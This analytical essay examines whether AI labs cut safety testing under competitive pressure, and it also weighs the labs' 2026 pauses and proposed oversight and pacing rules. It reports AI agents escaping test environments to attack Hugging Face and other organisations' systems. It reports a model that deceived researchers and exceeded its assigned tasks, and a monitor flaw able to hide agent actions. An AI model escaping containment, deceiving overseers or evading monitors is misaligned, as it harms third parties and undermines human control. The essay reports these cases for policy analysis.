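After speaking to eight people, the *Financial Times* reported on 11 April 2025, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from several months. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two. Some testers of o3, then OpenAI's upcoming model, had less than a week. OpenAI also ran many tests on earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released.

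OpenAI answered that it had automated many tests, and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which evaluates AI models, had early access to o3 and wrote that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time.

The reports give six months for GPT-4, one week for GPT-4o and less than a week for some testers of o3, but these figures measure different things. The six months and the "less than a week" are how long particular people had access to a model, while the single week is how long one team took to run one set of tests. An automated test can also do in an hour what once took a person days, and Hill and Stein's findings on protein researchers show that faster work isn't always worse. A decline in testing as steep as the figures suggest,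 in a market that stayed divided, would count against the steady pattern too, but the reports establish that some testers felt rushed in 2024 and 2025, not how much less testing OpenAI did.

### The weeks when Google was ahead

Google twice led Epoch AI's index for three weeks. The first lead ended on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. The *Financial Times* published its report during those three weeks, and OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April.

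The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI could cite these conditions to argue that the clause didn't invite a race to the bottom.

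The clause still makes OpenAI's requirements depend on another lab's carelessness, much as participants in Domingos and Han's experiment responded to a rival's unsafe choices. But a rival's release triggers the clause whether or not the market is close to tipping, so OpenAI could use it at any stage of the competition. OpenAI had also probably been drafting the document for longer than the three weeks in which Google was ahead.

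Google took the lead for the second time when it released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, The Information and *The Wall Street Journal* reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and the company delayed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer business, said that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for releasing the model that week. The memo is evidence that OpenAI felt pressure, but the projects it delayed were commercial, and the memo is not evidence that it cut a safety test.

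Google was ahead for about six of the roughly 94 weeks between September 2024 and June 2026, or 6 per cent of the time. OpenAI's hurried moments in April and December 2025 both fell in those six weeks. If they had come at random, the chance of that would be less than 0.5 per cent. This suggests that pressure rises sharply when a rival catches up or takes the lead, as it does in the closing-contest illustration when nobody knows the end date.

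That calculation overstates the case. A rival's spell in the lead ends when the lab releases a model that retakes it, so the last weeks of testing that model fall within the spell whether or not the lab hurries. Altman also declared the code red because Google had caught up, so its date was almost certain to fall within such a spell.

### Anthropic's rule on delay

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Axios reported that the new version makes delay depend on whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors carried on.

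OpenAI led Epoch's index throughout that month. By that measure, Anthropic had no lead when it adopted the rule, so the rule wouldn't have required it to delay anything. Anthropic might have used another measure, because the policy refers to what the company believes.

A dispute with the US Defense Department in the same weeks showed what a lab can lose by refusing business when it has close rivals. After Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use. Although the dispute was over how a customer could use the models rather than over testing, a customer could also switch to a rival if a lab delayed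 a release.

Earlier in February, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma gave no example of a step that Anthropic had dropped. "Constantly" would fit the steady pattern, but one word in a vague letter is weak evidence.

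### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests. Both labs then paused some of their work. Many of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

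| Made public | Lab | What the lab stopped | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The July attack, and signs of dangerous hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | As above |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | The intrusions during tests |
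| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Poor behavior in internal tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

The date in the second row comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the third row comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause.

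The pauses were expensive. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new security standards imposed significant costs and delays on its frontier research. Expanded monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by an estimated 20 per cent. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

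But the training pauses were short and partial, and OpenAI kept releasing models. The August measures had restricted the training and testing of GPT-6 Astra, but it came out in early September, and two smaller models followed later that month. Even if OpenAI did no useful work during the two weeks and 11 days in the table, it would have lost roughly 1 point of progress on Epoch's index at the recent rate.

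Just before the August announcement, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed models for severe risks. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson says in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) that research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the company's head of safety. Without knowing how many people assessed these risks before and after, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI weakened the work or only reorganized it.

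The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of OpenAI's cases, because the company gave up an improvement that customers would probably have noticed. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. In internal tests, it didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had set. Gangwar credits the story to *The Wall Street Journal*, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, credits it to *The New York Times*. Both describe the same decision, so they count as one case.

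The peak pattern predicted heavy cuts to safety in 2026, but the labs' most visible decisions favored safety. The pressure may still have been high, because a lab's decision also depends on how much it expects to lose from an accident. In the closing-contest illustration, evenly matched firms with one month left gain 10 by skipping a test and face an expected loss of 5 from a possible accident, so they skip it. If an incident persuades them that the expected loss is really 12, they run the test, even though the pressure hasn't changed.

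### Why the labs stopped

The incidents are the best-supported explanation for the pauses. OpenAI named the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for its August measures, and it restricted the kinds of work where the trouble had started, such as letting models run code or reach the internet. Anthropic also stopped work within weeks of disclosing its own incidents. If a lab's position in the race had decided when it paused, we would not expect two rivals to pause in the same month.

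OpenAI's other reason was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had set that stopping point when doing so required little sacrifice, but it took effect when a pause required a large one. Because the framework and the July attack both gave OpenAI reason to pause, the case can't show whether OpenAI would have obeyed the framework alone.

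Both chief executives said that progress had sped up. In The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman called it "extremely rapid" and said that OpenAI would act unilaterally until the whole field agreed on safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) dated the acceleration to roughly that summer and acknowledged that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Faster progress should raise both the value of a lead and the danger of an accident, so it could have led to more cuts or more pauses.

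Fear of regulation may have contributed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that more than 1,000 people in the technology industry signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. A lab that pauses on its own can argue that it doesn't need stricter rules. It can also ask for rules that bind its rivals, as Amodei did when he and Altman began calling for joint pacing in September.

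Liability is a plausible cause, though there is little direct evidence for it. It may be hard to prove that a lab was at fault when its model helps a stranger commit a crime, but if the lab's own agents break into another company's computers, the victim knows whom to sue. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Each could have a claim. More of the harm from this kind of accident therefore falls on the lab than with a misused chatbot, which should make the lab more careful.

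Planning a share sale could make a lab either more or less willing to delay a model. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations. They therefore faced pressure to keep offering better models. But investors might pay less for a company that seemed likely to cause a disaster, so a short pause before a share sale could be good business. Anthropic sold shares in November and disclosed its six-week delay less than two weeks after they began trading, too late for the announcement to affect the sale. The company may have been freer to delay once it had the money, but the dates alone can't show that.

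### What followed in October, November and December

Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI barred the models from the internet and had teams of agents look for ways out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research had also found new weaknesses in a pilot review. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

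In November OpenAI released two flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, to businesses and paying ChatGPT users. According to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both reached the "Critical" level for hacking and the "High" level for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model at the "High" level for speeding up AI research. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

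OpenAI therefore remained competitive after cancelling GPT-6.1. On one test of AI agents, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 per cent at a twentieth of the cost. No public account gives the time OpenAI spent testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which would show whether the company had changed its habits.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by an incident. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had taken steps on its own, including postponing pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety-related work from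 teams that make models more capable.

Moving those employees matters as much as the date, because a lab that was cutting safety to race would have moved them the other way. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models, a step the company calls experimental. The wait slows the feedback loop that might give a lab a lasting lead.

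*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American labs "are rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch's index. If the pause delays Anthropic's next release by the full six weeks, the company has given up several times the 0.3 points that separated it from OpenAI in June 2026.

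Anthropic's delay also goes beyond what the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to require. A lab that is rarely more than a few months ahead might well decide that it has no significant lead, in which case the policy would let it continue. The February rule change made a cut possible, but nine months later Anthropic chose a delay instead, which suggests that written rules are poor predictors of what labs will do.

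Amodei presents this as part of a consistent record in which Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges the record mixed. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. A delay to unreleased work is also hard for outsiders to verify, since only the company knows when it would otherwise have been ready to start.

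A former employee gives a different account of the pressure inside Anthropic. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, explains why he left in late summer. He credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including the delay and the transfer of researchers, but he came to worry about how high the bar was for any decision that might make the company fall behind.

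Zarkesh argues that good intentions can add to the pressure. Staff who believe their lab is safer than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so a reason to compromise on safety when its lead is in danger. This belief raises what *Racing to the Precipice* calls their enmity. Zarkesh adds that such a lab has a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because a more favorable view would make its own speed harder to justify.

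Zarkesh describes a gradual change at Anthropic. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. He also believes two safety policies gave way to competition. One was the old pause commitment. The other was Anthropic's decision, later reversed, to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a lab keeps no record of a business customer's exchanges with its models.

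If Zarkesh is right, the pressure came less from any single launch than from a belief that was always present. The pressure would then be continuous, as in the steady pattern, but its effects would accumulate, which the steady pattern doesn't predict. His letter is one person's interpretation, and he doesn't report any skipped tests.

### Leaks, announcements and missing numbers

Most evidence of cuts comes from employees who spoke to reporters, while most evidence of pauses comes from the labs themselves. A lab has no reason to announce that it shortened a test, or to keep quiet about a sacrifice such as a pause. Part of the apparent shift from cuts in 2023–2025 to pauses in 2026 could therefore come from a change in who supplied the information. That explanation is less likely for the periods after large incidents such as the one in July, when outsiders were watching the labs closely.

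News reports can also suggest a peak in shortened safety tests that didn't happen. Suppose labs make 100 releases, 20 of them at dramatic moments, such as when a rival overtakes them, and shorten the tests before a quarter of each kind. That makes 5 cuts at dramatic moments and 20 at quiet ones. If reporters find out about four-fifths of the cuts at dramatic moments and one-fifth of the others, they will report 4 of each. A reader who compared those counts with the number of releases of each kind would conclude that cuts were four times as common before dramatic releases, although the true rate was the same for both.

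Labs could remedy this by publishing the same figures for every release, such as the days between finishing a model and launching it, the hours testers spent on it, and any planned steps the lab left out. No lab does this. The best-known testing times come from three models made by one company. Google, Meta and xAI hardly appear in the news coverage after early 2023, but that doesn't mean they tested more.

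The dates of the pre-tipping windows are just as uncertain. Late 2023 looked like one at the time but turned out not to be, and nobody can yet say whether 2026 was. Someone who already knew about the safety cuts could also choose a window to fit them, by treating the launch of ChatGPT, or each new model from Google, as the moment when everything was at stake.

Three reported cuts were to testing or review before a launch: Bard in 2023, GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in 2025. If pressure were steady, three cuts would fall in three different years about 22 per cent of the time. If pressure followed the peak pattern, with each cut having a 60 per cent chance of falling in 2023 and a 20 per cent chance of falling in each later year, this would happen about 14 per cent of the time. The evidence therefore favors the steady pattern by only about three to two, before any allowance for biased reporting.

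The steady pattern fits the cuts slightly better than the peak pattern, because the cuts came in successive years, before launches that nobody expected to decide the market, and the clearest deadline was a rival's event. Even the steady pattern does not fit well, because pressure seems to have jumped whenever a rival caught up. Neither pattern predicted the pauses of 2026, which followed incidents and new evidence of danger far more closely than they followed changes in which lab was ahead.

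Anthropic's delay may soon be a better test than any of the earlier cases because the company stated its plan in advance. Amodei said that it would postpone pretraining beyond January if necessary. If a rival releases a much stronger model before then and Anthropic's security work is still unfinished, the company will have to choose publicly between finishing that work and keeping up with the rival.

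## When oversight should be strongest under each pattern

If pressure on safety peaks before a market tips, inspectors should be busiest in that window. If the pressure is steady, they should be equally busy all the time.

Suppose an inspector in the closing-contest illustration fines a firm 20 for each skipped test the inspector discovers. With one month left, level firms gain 10.0 by skipping and expect to lose 5 from a possible accident, so the inspector must catch at least one skipped test in four to deter them. With three months left, about one in 27 is enough, and with twelve months left the firms run the test without any inspection. In the divided market with a pool of 15 a month, the inspector must catch one in 20 every month indefinitely. An inspector with a small staff should therefore concentrate on close contests where lock-in is near, but spread visits evenly in a market that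 stays divided.

Under the peak pattern, labs also need to commit themselves before the window opens. If a lab can rewrite its own rule at any time, the pressure to skip a test is also pressure to rewrite the rule. Requiring notice before a lab drops its rule would help. In the illustration, level firms start skipping the test about four months before the end, so a firm that had to give six months' notice would have to announce its exit while the test was still worth running. It might give notice anyway to keep the option of skipping, but its rival would see this and could do the same.

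Steady pressure calls for permanent minimum standards and routine inspection. New York's emissions tests suggest that a strict standard can work even when competition is constant. Additional competitors had almost no effect on pass rates for the cars that faced the stricter standard.

Legal liability works under either pattern. If lawsuits raised the illustration's expected accident cost from 5 to 10, firms that are level would run the test until the last month, and firms sharing a pool of 15 would always run it. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, so liability does little to restrain a start-up that will close if it loses.

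### When nobody can date the window

A regulator that can't tell when a market is about to tip may increase scrutiny unnecessarily or miss the real window. As in the earlier example of a lab reading market signs, one quarter in 20 is a real window, and the signs appear in 80 per cent of real windows and 20 per cent of other quarters. Suppose extra scrutiny costs $100 million a quarter in staff and delayed products, and prevents all the extra harm that labs would cause in a window. The table gives the expected cost over 20 quarters.

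| Policy | Quarters of extra scrutiny | Total if a missed window costs $1 billion | Total if it costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra scrutiny | 0 | $1.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Scrutiny when the signs appear | 4.6 | $0.7 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Permanent scrutiny | 20 | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |

Most of the 4.6 quarters are false alarms, but acting on the signs is still cheapest if a missed window costs $1 billion. Permanent scrutiny becomes cheapest once a missed window costs more than about $7.7 billion, a low figure for a catastrophe. So even if pressure does peak, a regulator that can't tell when the peak will come may do best to act as though pressure were steady. Waiting for signs also leaves inspectors less time to learn how a lab's systems work.

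### Making it easier to switch

Governments could also try to lower the peak by making the market less valuable to win. Data portability lets customers take their stored data, such as an assistant's record of earlier conversations, to another supplier. If portability cut the switching cost in Farrell and Klemperer's two-period example from $3 to $1, the winner's later profit and early loss would both fall to about $1.

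Such measures work best early. Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that keeping a market open to newcomers is far easier than reopening it later. Many competition officials have admitted to them that their agencies missed or underestimated the forces that produced today's dominant technology companies.

Easy switching could reduce safety by turning one short contest into a continuing rivalry. Evenly matched firms competing for a single prize of 100 skip the test only in the last four months, but if the prize became a pool of 15 a month, they would skip it every month. But a lead should also fade sooner when customers can leave easily. If it lasted two months instead of four, firms would skip the test only if the pool exceeded 25 a month. Whether portability improves safety therefore depends on how much it shortens leads and how much it shrinks the prize.

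Opening up a market can also remove a monopolist's freedom to hold products back. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, recounts how the telephone company AT&T invented the answering machine but kept it off the market for fear of harming its own business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made the company license its patents to others, and follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 per cent. That was good for customers, but the same freedom could let a monopolist withhold a dangerous AI model.

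### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause is a promise to give a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, originally to make the distribution of AI's benefits fairer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether it could also make a race safer, using the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. The clause changes a team's enmity, *e*, which is how much it minds losing, to

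*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*)

where *τ* is the share of the prize that the winner gives away and *d* is the part of each donated dollar that the firms regard as lost. If they value a donated dollar at 80 cents, *d* is 0.2.

In the earlier example, the leader was 0.25 ahead with an enmity of 0.5, and chose a safety level of 0.5. If the winner has to give away about 56 per cent of the prize, enmity falls to 0.25. That is no more than the lead, so the leader chooses to be fully safe. It keeps less than half of the prize, but its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89 because it no longer risks a disaster.

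Under the same formula, the clause has no effect if firms place no value on the donations. With *d* at 1, the clause shrinks both the prize and what a disaster would destroy, so the leader has as much reason to gamble as before. The result is different in the closing-contest illustration because an accident there causes a fixed loss of 5. Halving that prize would halve the gain from skipping the test, even for firms that care only about profit. A windfall clause should therefore have more effect on firms that would lose something besides the prize in an accident, or that care about where the money goes.

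Bova and colleagues also considered when firms should sign the clause. Before anyone knows who is ahead, firms have to pledge the whole prize to guarantee full safety. Once they know, a smaller share is enough. But waiting is risky, because the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, and persuading them all takes time. Firms that signed early would rarely want to abandon the clause later, though the leader would want to weaken it. This assumes that the winner pays, but O'Keefe and colleagues warned that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

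OpenAI once had a milder limit on its investors' gains. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports that OpenAI promised Microsoft a share of future profits up to 100 times its initial investment. In late 2024, other investors put in $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business without such caps. OpenAI agreed on a new structure with two state attorneys general in October 2025. A limit on the winner's gains is hard to keep if the firm needs investors' money to keep competing.

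The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, now owns about a quarter of OpenAI. OpenAI points out that this stake will be worth more as the company succeeds. Under a windfall clause, good causes benefit whichever firm wins, but the foundation's stake gains value only if OpenAI does well. The stake may therefore give OpenAI's staff another reason to want to beat their rivals.

### Rules that bind every lab

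In 2026, a summer of rapid progress led many people at AI companies to want a slowdown, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no lab could risk slowing down alone. A rule that applies to every lab removes that risk. If both firms in the illustration must run the test, neither falls behind, and each avoids an expected loss of 5.

But requiring one test doesn't change the value of a lead, so firms that are level near the end of the race still gain just as much from any other shortcut that adds the same lead, such as reducing monitoring after launch. Regulators would have to keep adding rules as labs found new shortcuts, or limit the speed of development directly. These rules might not apply to labs in other countries at all.

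A common rule could also make every lab rely on the same test and miss the same flaw. Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers build nearly identical products with similar weaknesses. Regulators could reduce that danger by specifying the result labs must achieve and letting each lab choose how to demonstrate it, though this would make their evidence harder to compare.

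### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a commitment that would take effect late in a race. OpenAI wrote that it feared a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

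Two years might be early enough to prevent a final rush, but the Charter doesn't specify who should judge the rival's chances and values. The promise to step aside is also easiest to keep when a firm is well behind, which is when it matters least. In the illustration with one month left, a firm 2 units behind gives up a 2 per cent chance of winning by stepping aside, while a level firm gives up a 50 per cent chance. A level firm could also deny that its rival was going to win.

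It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles no longer mentioned stepping aside, although the Charter was still on the company's website in late June. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, OpenAI acknowledges in the new principles that it may at times need to work with other AGI projects to solve safety problems before moving forward, which is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the race. In November OpenAI said it wanted many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. That aim is in tension with a promise to help one project finish first.

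### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. This is the petition mentioned earlier in connection with a coordinated slowdown. Fortune (2026) quotes it as saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask any lab to slow down. If pressure peaks, it is right to develop the tools first, since labs in a close contest would have little time to design them.

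Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the proposal's three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each lab with access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, labs in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain rate might have to pass alignment checks before further development. The labs could also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step is to seek similar coordination worldwide.

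Embedded evaluators could notice a skipped test whenever it happened, so nobody would need to work out when oversight should be strongest. Their independence is less certain. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator paid by the lab it evaluates has much the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency paid by the borrower it rates. A regulator could choose the evaluators and bill the labs for them, so that evaluators would not risk losing a client by reporting bad news.

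A speed limit would be harder to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the lab might see the difference, so the second step may depend on the first.

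The White House accord of 29 September is less demanding. Six technology companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, assign verification to an internal team, use an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines or penalties. Gan doubts that the accord would slow the race.

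Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If the window before the market tips falls in 2026 or 2027, the audits will start too late to help. They may also be too infrequent, since the leading model has often changed within weeks.

Amodei and OpenAI both published new proposals on 30 November. Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards. Labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The standards would also limit how much smarter than people AI could become, though that limit could rise over time.

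| Measure | When it acts | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter promise | When a rival is close to AGI | Only by removing a competitor |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Prepares tools for later use | Not yet |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Constantly | No |
| Amodei's capability checkpoints | When a model reaches a set capability | Yes, until it passes |
| Amodei's limits on computing power or self-improvement | Constantly | Yes |
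| White House accord | Constantly | No |
| Illinois SB 315's audits | Every year from 2028 | Not directly |
| Amodei's November proposals for testing and oversight | Constantly | Only if a test can block a model |
| OpenAI's November thresholds | When a model reaches a set capability | Yes, until safeguards are adequate |

Most of these measures are triggered by what a model can do, so they become stricter as models become more dangerous. None becomes stricter because rivals are level or customers are about to be locked in. This is practical because labs can test capabilities, but nobody can reliably tell when a window of high competitive pressure will open or close. However, a lab in a close contest would have a strong reason to conclude that its model was just below the threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.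 Someone who gains nothing from a finding of low capability would need to check any such measurement.

### The antitrust objection to joint slowing

Labs that agree to slow down together may be breaking US antitrust law. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat such an agreement as an output restriction, a deal between competitors to produce less. If that is its only purpose, the deal is illegal however good the motive. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, a court weighs how it helps and harms competition. Labs that jointly pay for safety research but set their own timetables therefore face much less legal risk than labs that agree on a slower pace.

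Such deals are legally risky partly because outsiders can't easily tell a safety agreement from a cartel. A joint slowdown would save the labs money on computing power whether or not it made anyone safer, and customers would wait longer for better products.

Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that, by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

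Others reply that the labs don't need an exemption to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit such legitimate collaboration. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One asked for prompt answers to companies that submit a plan for review.

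This reply applies better to sharing test methods or warnings about attacks than to slowing the pace. Mondaq cites a 2014 government statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats, but notes that the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The most clearly legal kinds of cooperation therefore do little to slow the race for a lead. A law that set limits for every lab would avoid much of the problem, because the labs would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. Labs that want to act jointly need to seek approval well before a window opens, since a review could take longer than a short window lasts.

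### Rules that protect the largest labs

Safety rules may also keep newcomers out. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $100 million spends half. AI Central argues that the White House accord describes teams and committees its signatories already have, so turning it into law would cost them little and their smaller rivals a lot. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down.

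These objections raise a problem of timing, because rules that drive out smaller labs could push a divided market closer to tipping. The remaining labs might then compete for dominance and face the peak in pressure that the rules were meant to contain. But the objections don't show that the rules would fail to prevent accidents, and with fewer labs building dangerous systems, a disaster could start in fewer places.

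Regulators could limit the damage to competition by applying the most expensive rules only to models above a set level of capability. Most start-ups would then avoid the cost. But a small lab whose model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to pay it in full, since the harm doesn't depend on the size of the company.
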